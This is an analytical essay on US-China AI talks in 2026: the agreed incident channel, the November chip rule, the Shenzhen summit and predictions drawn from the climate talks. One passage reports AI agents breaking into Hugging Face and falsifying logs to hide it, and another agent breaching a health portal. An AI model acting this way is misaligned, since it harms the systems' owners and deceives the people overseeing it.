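Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks were expected shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. On September 3, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had still not held an official dialogue in more than two years, while incidents multiplied.

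The two teams finally discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel. The AI talks were easy to hold because the trade negotiators were already meeting, but this arrangement may also make them more likely to end if the trade talks break down.

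By the same method used for climate, the AI channel lapsed for about 16 of the 36.5 months between Woodside and December 1, 2026, or 43 percent. The lapse ran from Trump's inauguration to the end of the Beijing summit. The share happens to match the one for climate, although the AI record is much shorter. Beijing never suspended the AI talks. As with climate, the other 57 percent overstates the contact between the two governments, because most of those months passed without a meeting.

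### Two texts for one agreement

The two governments announced the results of Xi's visit separately, on September 25 and 26. The table gives the American wording from the fact sheet that Tulsa Today reprinted and the Chinese wording from the list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
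| **Purpose** | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

In both texts, the November meeting is the "next exchange", so the governments evidently consider their September talks part of the dialogue. Two days later, Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

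*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the two names reflect Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence". Specialists usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An American official who read the text that way would exclude an accident with a less capable system, which Chinese officials would include. Trump probably did not mean this, since he uses the term for AI in general. But the White House defined it only as a name for "the applicable emerging technologies", which does not help an official decide whether to make a call.

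Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

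Two recent cases show how much the choice of trigger matters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. That breach would meet Triolo's trigger but perhaps not Chan's, because no hospital closed. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would not cover that case, because it happened in a third country.

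It is also unclear who would answer a message sent through the channel. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but that connected two governments whose own forces controlled the weapons. Private companies run most advanced AI systems, and a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that a company has not reported. Triolo said both countries would therefore first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and probably some technical staff to assess them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that when leaders endorse talks without agencies that can test models and set thresholds, the result is "a channel rather than a process". The agreement therefore depends on each government taking steps at home that neither text commits it to.

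The governments also did not settle what they would share. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other, and the Greek technology site InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), added that the White House gave no starting date. The most useful warning might describe exactly how an agent got past a network's defences, but that would also show a rival how to do the same thing deliberately. Triolo thought that the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

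The agreement has some value despite these gaps. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow. But a dialogue with no agenda and a channel with no rules are modest results by the standard applied to the climate texts.

### The chip rule of November 16

In November Bessent described the next steps to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American group that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the two countries were establishing a direct channel to warn each other quickly of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither September text had mentioned testing.

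Less than a week later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had focused on chip shipments, but Chinese companies could still rent time on American chips in other countries' data centers. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need permission to sell to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

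The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because Washington fears companies will divert them from there. Data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The department exempted some commercial systems that recommend products or posts, and qualifying shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries.

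Washington's reasons for adopting the rule had little to do with the AI dialogue. The House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access in January. Critics in Congress accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep China from getting chips. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thought the immediate cause was the controversy that had just led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign.

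Yet Bessent was central to both the AI dialogue and the chip rule. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through. Kerry could tell Beijing that solar sanctions were outside his authority, but Bessent would find it hard to say the same about chips. If Chinese officials raise the rule in the AI dialogue, as they raised export controls in Geneva, they will be talking to someone who can change it.

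Beijing responded the next day. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said China would take "necessary measures". Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue or the incident channel in its reported remarks. The presidents' consensus included the AI agreement, so the commerce ministry's complaint could extend to it, but both ministries presented the dispute as being about trade and supply chains.

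### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither the Chinese account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi also said, without naming a dispute, that the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

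Bessent later described more specifically what they had agreed on AI. He told CNBC that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would extend the principle of the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to much of modern warfare.

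It would also be much harder to keep. A country gives up little by leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to humans, but armies want AI partly because it acts faster than people. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces had sought this speed. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations. VOA also reported that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions.

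Trump's own remarks were even vaguer. He said he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He also said during the trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That position would allow a hotline but little that would bind American companies.

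### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. VOA had reported that the two sides were likely to hold it around the APEC summit, but the Chinese account of the presidents' meeting does not mention one. Officials could have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, since Bessent was there with Trump. A missed date would be the first sign of trouble in the new dialogue, but it would not prove linkage, because the planned start of the talks had already slipped by more than two months without any dispute over chips.

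The incident channel was probably not working by the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent had said earlier that month that the countries were still establishing it, and Xi did not say in his published remarks that it had opened. Trump's admission about definitions also suggests that the presidents had not agreed on what counted as an incident, which the channel's users would need to know to decide when to call. China refused to answer an existing crisis line after the 2023 balloon incident, so even a working AI channel would not guarantee a conversation.

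Beijing did not publicly link the exchange or the channel to the chip rule in its responses of November 17 or its account of Shenzhen. In August 2022, it had listed the climate talks among its countermeasures within three days of Pelosi's arrival in Taiwan. This time, Xi called for more coordination on AI on the third day after the announcement.

### Linkage and separation in the AI record

| Event | Evidence |
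|---|---|
| **Chinese delegates turn to export controls in Geneva, May 2024** | Linkage of subjects within the talks |
| **The presidents agree on nuclear weapons while chip controls remain, November 2024** | Separation, on an easy subject |
| **The talks end under Trump, January 2025** | Neither, because Washington had lost interest |
| **The presidents agree to new talks a month after the distillation memo, May 2026** | Separation |
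| **Officials discuss AI during trade consultations, September 2026** | Linkage to another area of cooperation |
| **Xi asks for AI coordination three days after the chip rule, November 2026** | Separation, at least in public |

The events in Geneva and Shenzhen are consistent with each other. In Geneva, Chinese officials raised chips at an AI meeting but did not make the meeting conditional on them. Beijing may want to keep the dialogue open because it offers another place to complain about export controls. Raising chips in the talks is a milder form of linkage than the 2022 suspension, but it could still lead to a dialogue that meets on schedule and achieves little on safety.

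Beijing had also criticized American guidance on overseas chip sales in June of that year and still held the September talks. But lawyers regarded the guidance as "more a clarification than a brand-new curb" (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*), so the dispute was a weak test. The November rule is a stronger test because it takes away computing power that Chinese companies were using.

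Other contacts also continued that week. Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In 2022 China had cancelled meetings on military safety at sea along with its climate talks. Xi therefore seems to have been protecting the whole relationship in November 2026, not AI in particular. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Chinese trade expert He Weiwen described the rule as a source of friction that the countries had to manage to prevent further deterioration.

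China had strong reasons to protect the dialogue. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that officials in Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as their best hope of stopping more. Trump gave them some encouragement by suggesting that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Suspending a dialogue he had personally approved would have made his help less likely.

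China could also retaliate without touching the AI talks. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and other electronics, to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Retaliating this way would keep the dispute within trade and technology, as Beijing did when it limited its response to the 2014 hacking indictment to cyber issues. The wider trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng, and the 90 days allowed to existing data centers end in mid-February. Chinese companies may then start losing access to the chips, which would give Beijing a stronger reason to retaliate than it had in Shenzhen.

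## What the climate record predicts for AI

The climate channel closed three times between 2013 and 2026. It lapsed twice and was suspended once. Three closures are too few to give a forecast as a percentage, but they support four predictions about the AI talks, each specific enough that later events could prove it wrong.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **New agreements will cluster around leaders' summits** | Officials settle the rules of the incident channel at a working meeting, months from any summit |
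| **A crisis over Taiwan may suspend the talks** | AI officials keep meeting through a crisis as serious as that of August 2022 |
| **A change of US policy is the greater danger** | The talks survive a change of president, or a Chinese suspension outlasts the American lapse of 2025–26 |
| **National action will matter more than joint texts** | A joint text leads either government to adopt a safety rule it had resisted |

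### Agreements at summits

From the 2013 HFC deal to the 2023 Sunnylands statement, the two governments announced most of their climate agreements at or just before a meeting of their presidents. The two joint texts of 2021 were exceptions, but the first came just before Biden's climate summit and the second during the Glasgow conference.

So far, every bilateral AI agreement that the governments have announced has also come from a meeting of presidents, while the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 produced nothing. A fourth summit of 2026 was expected in December, at the G20 meeting in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rules for the incident channel are more likely to come from a summit like that than from a working meeting.

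With four summits in a year, however, the prediction is easy to satisfy. If an agreement counts as near a summit when it falls within two weeks before or after one, the four summits cover nearly a third of the year, and about that share of agreements would fall near a summit by chance. A year with only one summit would be a better test.

Summits may also do little more than set the date of an announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that this happened with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons to keep people in control of a launch, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studies AI policy, adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue gives them another summit result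 to list and makes them look responsible.

### A crisis over Taiwan

In August 2022 Beijing suspended the climate talks within three days of Pelosi's arrival in Taiwan. Kimmel points to similar major pullbacks on other subjects after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

Beijing's view of the AI talks makes them a plausible target. Geopolitechs compared the Geneva round with earlier climate dialogues, which China had treated both as technical discussions and as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship. It based the comparison mainly on the Chinese delegation, in which diplomats led and the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies with more technical knowledge supported them.

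Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave this reading more direct support in September 2026 when he called the AI dialogue "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If the talks exist partly to support the relationship, Beijing has a reason to protect them while it wants good relations and to stop them when it wants to show that relations are bad.

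The main argument against this prediction is that the AI talks are held under a trade mechanism, so a crisis like that of 2022 might not interrupt them. Beijing kept its economic talks with Washington that year because it hoped for lower tariffs. In September 2026 the two sides discussed AI under their trade consultation mechanism, and China's commerce ministry promised close contact on follow-up work there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, chaired that round. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that a second round was planned for November 27 under the same mechanism, but it is unclear whether it took place.

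But the same arrangement exposes them to trade disputes, and one may begin soon. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. On November 25 the United States announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20 percent on China, and China reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Beijing has shown some restraint. On November 24, eight days after the American chip rule, it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension lasts only until January 27, so Beijing can resume the ban soon after the truce ends. Moving the AI talks out of the trade mechanism would partly protect them from a tariff war, but might make them easier to suspend in a dispute over Taiwan.

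The prediction is tentative because the climate record contains only one such suspension in about 93 months when both governments wanted talks. Beijing did not break off contact when Taiwan's president met McCarthy in California in 2023, so a lesser dispute over the island would probably not cause a suspension.

### A change of American policy

American lapses kept the climate channel closed for at least six times as long as China's suspension did. The United States has let the AI talks lapse once, and neither country has suspended them.

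A change of president can also undo what experts thought was common ground between the two countries. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate agreement between the two countries on every major category of AI risk except privacy. One of the most important American documents was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked before the study came out.

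All three lapses began when Trump took office, so they may reflect one politician more than American elections in general. George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Kyoto process suggests that the problem extends beyond Trump for climate, on which the two parties have disagreed for decades. AI policy has had more continuity. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Trump began the chip controls in 2020 and Biden expanded them, and that both presidents were willing to negotiate with Beijing on some matters. Trump also restarted the AI talks, which he never did for climate.

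His support for them does not look very firm, though. After the Beijing summit he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs. Alarm over Mythos revived American interest. If no comparable shock follows, that interest could fade and the talks could lapse even without an election.

A new president might instead want much more from Beijing. Yassamin Ansari, the Democratic congresswoman who spoke at COP31, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. A president who agreed with her would probably keep the dialogue but use it to seek limits that Trump opposes. Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to trust an offer that a successor might withdraw.

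### Ties that no president controls

One response to this danger is to rely on people outside government. Yaqi Li makes the case for this in a China Focus prize essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Li argues that official cooperation on AI policy broke down in 2025, but joint research grew.

Its main example is a dialogue on AI and security between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which began in October 2019. The two institutions have held twelve rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war, the 2022 crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. In 2024 the participants published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026.

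Yaqi Li contrasts unofficial US–China AI contacts with climate cooperation, which shrank sharply when it lost its political sponsors in Trump's first term. The comparison is uneven because it sets those contacts against official climate talks. Some climate ties, such as California's agreements with China, also outlasted their sponsors in Washington.

Other evidence suggests that research ties can outlast official ones. In 2017 China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). But most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author. Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua is the Chinese partner in the Brookings dialogue, wrote in September 2026 that chances for direct contact between researchers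 had become "increasingly limited". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that cooperation had grown.

Even a durable dialogue may have little influence. Yaqi Li concedes that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the American agency that sets technical standards. In China, the research bodies are closer to the government, which gives them more influence but makes foreigners doubt their independence. Unofficial contacts can preserve knowledge and relationships when official talks lapse, but they cannot commit a government to answer an emergency call.

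### National action before joint texts

China built most of its solar farms for its own reasons, and the US Congress passed its largest climate law while talks between the two countries were suspended. The clearest effect of a US–China joint statement was on China's 2035 target, which covered methane and other gases, as China had promised at Sunnylands.

National action has also had a larger effect on AI so far than joint US–China texts, none of which has changed who can use a powerful model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from public use, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American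 users.

MacCarthy and Schonander want joint talks to support national action. They draw on a proposal by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for "parallel" steps. Each government would explain how it tests models and limits their dangers, and each would adopt whatever it found useful. Neither would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. If the talks were suspended, those precautions would remain, much as China's climate targets did when climate talks were suspended in 2022.

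Some measures, however, can't be carried out by each country separately. The incident channel needs one country to send a warning and the other to receive it, so a national policy can't replace it. More generally, China's solar boom needed no treaty because it was profitable, and governments may not find AI safety profitable in the same way.

### AI development is harder to observe

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015, the US and Chinese governments made promises on climate and hacking. China's climate promises included a large cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output. Outsiders can estimate emissions from fuel use and industrial production, and private researchers kept doing this for the United States after Washington stopped reporting to the UN. On hacking, each government promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its own companies. Kimmel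 calls this promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

AI development falls between the two. Large data centers are hard to hide, and the November chip rule depends on suppliers being able to measure how much computing power a customer rents. But computing power is an imperfect guide to what a system can do, and outsiders cannot tell whether a laboratory tested a model properly or what the tests showed.

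The R Street Institute, a Washington research group that favours free markets, advises talking to China about AI but signing nothing. Its main reason is that a binding agreement would put a country that complied at a disadvantage to one that cheated. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934, after other navies had planned their fleets around the limits. The paper also cites the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street argues that cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

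The Soviet example supports that argument much better than the Japanese one. Accurate measurement gives warning of a broken promise but does not prevent it. Battleships were easy to count, and the naval treaty still failed because Japan openly left it.

In the earlier example of countries A and B, the threat to end cooperation deterred cheating if governments valued next year's gain at two-thirds of this year's or more. That threshold assumed that each country would discover the other's cheating within a year. If detection takes two years, the threshold rises to 82 percent, and if it takes five, to 92 percent. Governments patient enough to keep a promise on emissions might therefore break one on AI if cheating there takes longer to detect.

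This difference strengthens the prediction about national action, because a government will not rely heavily on a promise it cannot check. It also makes summit texts vaguer. After the Shenzhen meeting, neither government explained how anyone would monitor human control of military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The difference also adds to the danger from American politics, because a new president could accuse Beijing of cheating and Beijing would struggle to disprove it.

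### Restraint may cost an advantage

Building solar farms gives a country electricity and an export industry, but delaying a powerful AI model may cause it to fall behind its rival. This suggests that governments will take less unilateral action on AI than China took on clean energy.

Unlike with most emissions cuts, what a country loses by delaying an AI release depends on whether its rival also delays. Suppose countries A and B are each about to release a dangerous model. Each delay makes both countries safer, which is worth 6 to each country. If only one delays, it loses 10 by falling behind, and its rival gains 3 by getting ahead. If both delay, neither falls behind, and each loses only 2 in sales.

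| | B delays | B does not delay |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A +10, B +10 | A −4, B +9 |
| **A does not delay** | A +9, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

If A is confident that B will delay, A does better by delaying too, getting 10 instead of 9, but if A expects B to go ahead, A does better by going ahead. A believable promise from B therefore changes A's best choice, whereas in the emissions example A gained by not cutting whatever B did. A joint text could then matter more for AI than it did for climate, which counts against the fourth prediction.

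The result depends on the value of a lead. If it exceeds 4, each country prefers to release its model while the other waits, and the free-rider problem returns. Trump and many American policymakers describe AI as a race with a single winner, which implies a value far above 4. B's promise must also be believable, which is unlikely for now because observation is poor. National action will therefore probably still matter more than joint texts, but there may be too little of it.

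Some safety work is profitable. Users value a model less if it invents facts or writes faulty code, so companies have reason to fix these faults whatever Beijing and Washington agree. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a model more capable, so a government may not want to share the results with a rival. Governments are therefore likely to leave much of this work to their own companies and to disagree over who should hold back.

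### An incident may need an answer within hours

China's 101-day suspension of the climate talks had no clear effect on emissions, because power plants take years to build. An AI accident, by contrast, could cause harm within hours. Xiao warns that governments might have little time or information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and that an accident could trigger retaliation.

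If incidents serious enough to need a call happened at random, once a year on average, a 101-day suspension would have about a 24 percent chance of including at least one. The real danger would be greater, because a suspension is most likely during a crisis. An unexplained intrusion into a power company's network looks far more like an attack when Chinese missiles are flying over Taiwan.

Speed therefore makes a suspension of talks over Taiwan much more harmful for AI than for climate, though the harm might also make Beijing less willing to suspend them. Speed also slightly weakens the prediction about summits, since an accident could force officials to agree on something when their presidents have no plans to meet. The effect on American policy is uncertain. A frightening incident brought Trump back to the talks, but an accident that Americans blamed on China might lead a president to leave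 them.

### When China also needs the channel

In the earlier bargaining example, the government that started a suspension lost 1 unit a month and its partner lost 4. Now suppose that China also needs the channel and loses 5 a month without it. A suspension that would gain it 6 is then worth continuing for only 1.2 months, or about 36 days. By that time Washington has lost 4.8, less than half of the 10 it would lose by conceding, so it has no reason to give in. Beijing can work this out in advance, so it has little reason to suspend the channel.

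| | China's loss per month | China's gain | Longest suspension that pays | Washington's loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talks that China needs little** | 1 | 6 | 6 months | 24 |
| **A channel that China also needs** | 5 | 6 | 1.2 months | 4.8 |
| **The same channel, with a gain from the suspension itself** | 5 | 30 | 6 months | 24 |

The last row shows that this protection is limited. If a show of anger over Taiwan is itself worth 30 to Xi, he can again accept six months.

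A monthly figure is also misleading when the losses come from rare accidents. Losing 5 a month might mean a 5 percent chance each month of an accident that does 100 in damage because nobody could call. A government that closed the channel for two months would then have about a 90 percent chance of losing nothing, and a leader under pressure might take that chance. In 2022 Beijing cancelled military meetings that made its own forces safer, and the next year it refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon.

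Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much it needs an AI channel. If Xi's call in Shenzhen for closer coordination reflects real concern, a suspension would now hurt Beijing more than before. Beijing could still avoid most of that harm by suspending the dialogue but leaving the emergency line open, which would be the least self-damaging way to punish Washington over Taiwan.

### What to discuss and what to leave out

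The climate talks offer some guidance for designing the AI talks, though several of the most attractive ideas have never been properly tested.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange between technical experts, without bargaining or discussion of export controls. The experts would compare ways of testing models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose using the talks to make China restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify; China would see such a demand as an attempt to hold back its industry. The two cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter chip controls but agrees that the safety talks should not cover them.

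The climate working group tried to leave a trade dispute out of its talks in 2024, and it kept meeting despite new American tariffs on clean technology. This is fair evidence that such exclusions help talks survive, at least while relations are improving. Leaving chips out of AI talks would be a larger sacrifice than leaving out solar cells was, and Chinese officials may raise chips anyway when Bessent is present.

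As a related precaution, Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would help, but the talks do not seem to depend on it. Washington issued its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead. The climate talks also continued despite the hacking indictment of 2014.

Kimmel tried to find out which AI topics the two governments could keep discussing despite tension between them. The raters were seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six participants in Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts. They scored each of twelve topics from 1 to 5 for its value in reducing serious risks and for the chance that official talks could make progress on it.

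Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the scores, the top topics were AI's possible help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

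The survey used a very small sample of thirteen people, found through professional contacts and referrals. If one of the seven officials changed a rating by two points, the officials' average would move by almost 0.3. All seven had served the American government, so the survey is little evidence of what Beijing would accept. The gap between the groups is still a useful warning, because the people who had officially negotiated with China expected less.

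The leading topics for AI talks resemble the climate subjects on which the US and China agreed most easily. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, just as neither wanted methane explosions in its mines. Such topics suit a first round of talks, but success on them would not show that the two governments could agree to limit their own companies.

Both countries would lose little by following R Street's advice to sign nothing at this stage. R Street accepts crisis channels and voluntary norms and objects only to enforceable limits, which neither government has proposed. The climate texts were also voluntary and bound neither country. The United States missed its 2025 target without a penalty. But those texts changed so little because they were voluntary. A permanent rule against binding agreements would therefore exclude the one kind of agreement that might get both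 countries to delay a dangerous model.

R Street also objects to Bessent's leading role because a finance ministry has no expertise in AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander would pair senior officials with technical experts on both sides. The climate working group had this structure in 2024, but it worked only as long as both governments supported it.

### Keeping contact during a suspension

The most useful protection would be a group of technical staff who keep working when their governments suspend the dialogue. The two governments could state in advance that a suspension of political talks does not cover the people who send and receive warnings. No one has tested this arrangement. The climate working group had not yet met when Beijing suspended the talks, and Kerry and Xie stayed in contact because of their friendship, without a rule protecting that contact.

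Even if technical contacts were exempted in advance from any suspension of dialogue, a government could still order its technicians to stop answering. The exemption would only make that a separate decision, which officials would have to defend. That might be enough to keep the contacts open in a moderate crisis, when Beijing wants to show anger without much danger to itself, but probably not in a war over Taiwan.

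Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Contacts in trade agencies would be vulnerable to a tariff war. Military officers have relevant experience, and the two militaries held their fourth working group meeting on crisis communication in early November 2026, according to Global Times. But Beijing cut military contacts in 2022 along with the climate talks. Agencies that already handle computer security might be less exposed to both kinds of dispute, but that is a guess. As of mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

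Regular practice, such as weekly test messages between the two offices, might also help. Answering a message during a crisis would then be routine, and refusing would be an obvious break with habit. The refused call of 2023 is a reason to try this, but the climate record has no comparable case, because no climate official ever had to answer within the hour.

The Clean Energy Research Center partly tested the use of fixed terms and money promised in advance. Its mandate ran through 2020, so it did not need a new decision from Trump to continue. A joint research programme on AI could have the same protection. Bucknall and colleagues think that methods for verifying claims about AI systems are among the safest subjects for rivals to study together. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements, which helped later arms control. Such research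 would also make it easier for each country to see whether the other is keeping its promises on AI. Joint promises are weak now because this is hard to observe.

Governments can sometimes help a rival without any agreement. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks. A government that finds a simple way to stop AI agents from escaping a test could send it to its rival for the same reason, even while talks are suspended. AI methods may be harder to share safely, since a description of a defence can also reveal how to get around it.
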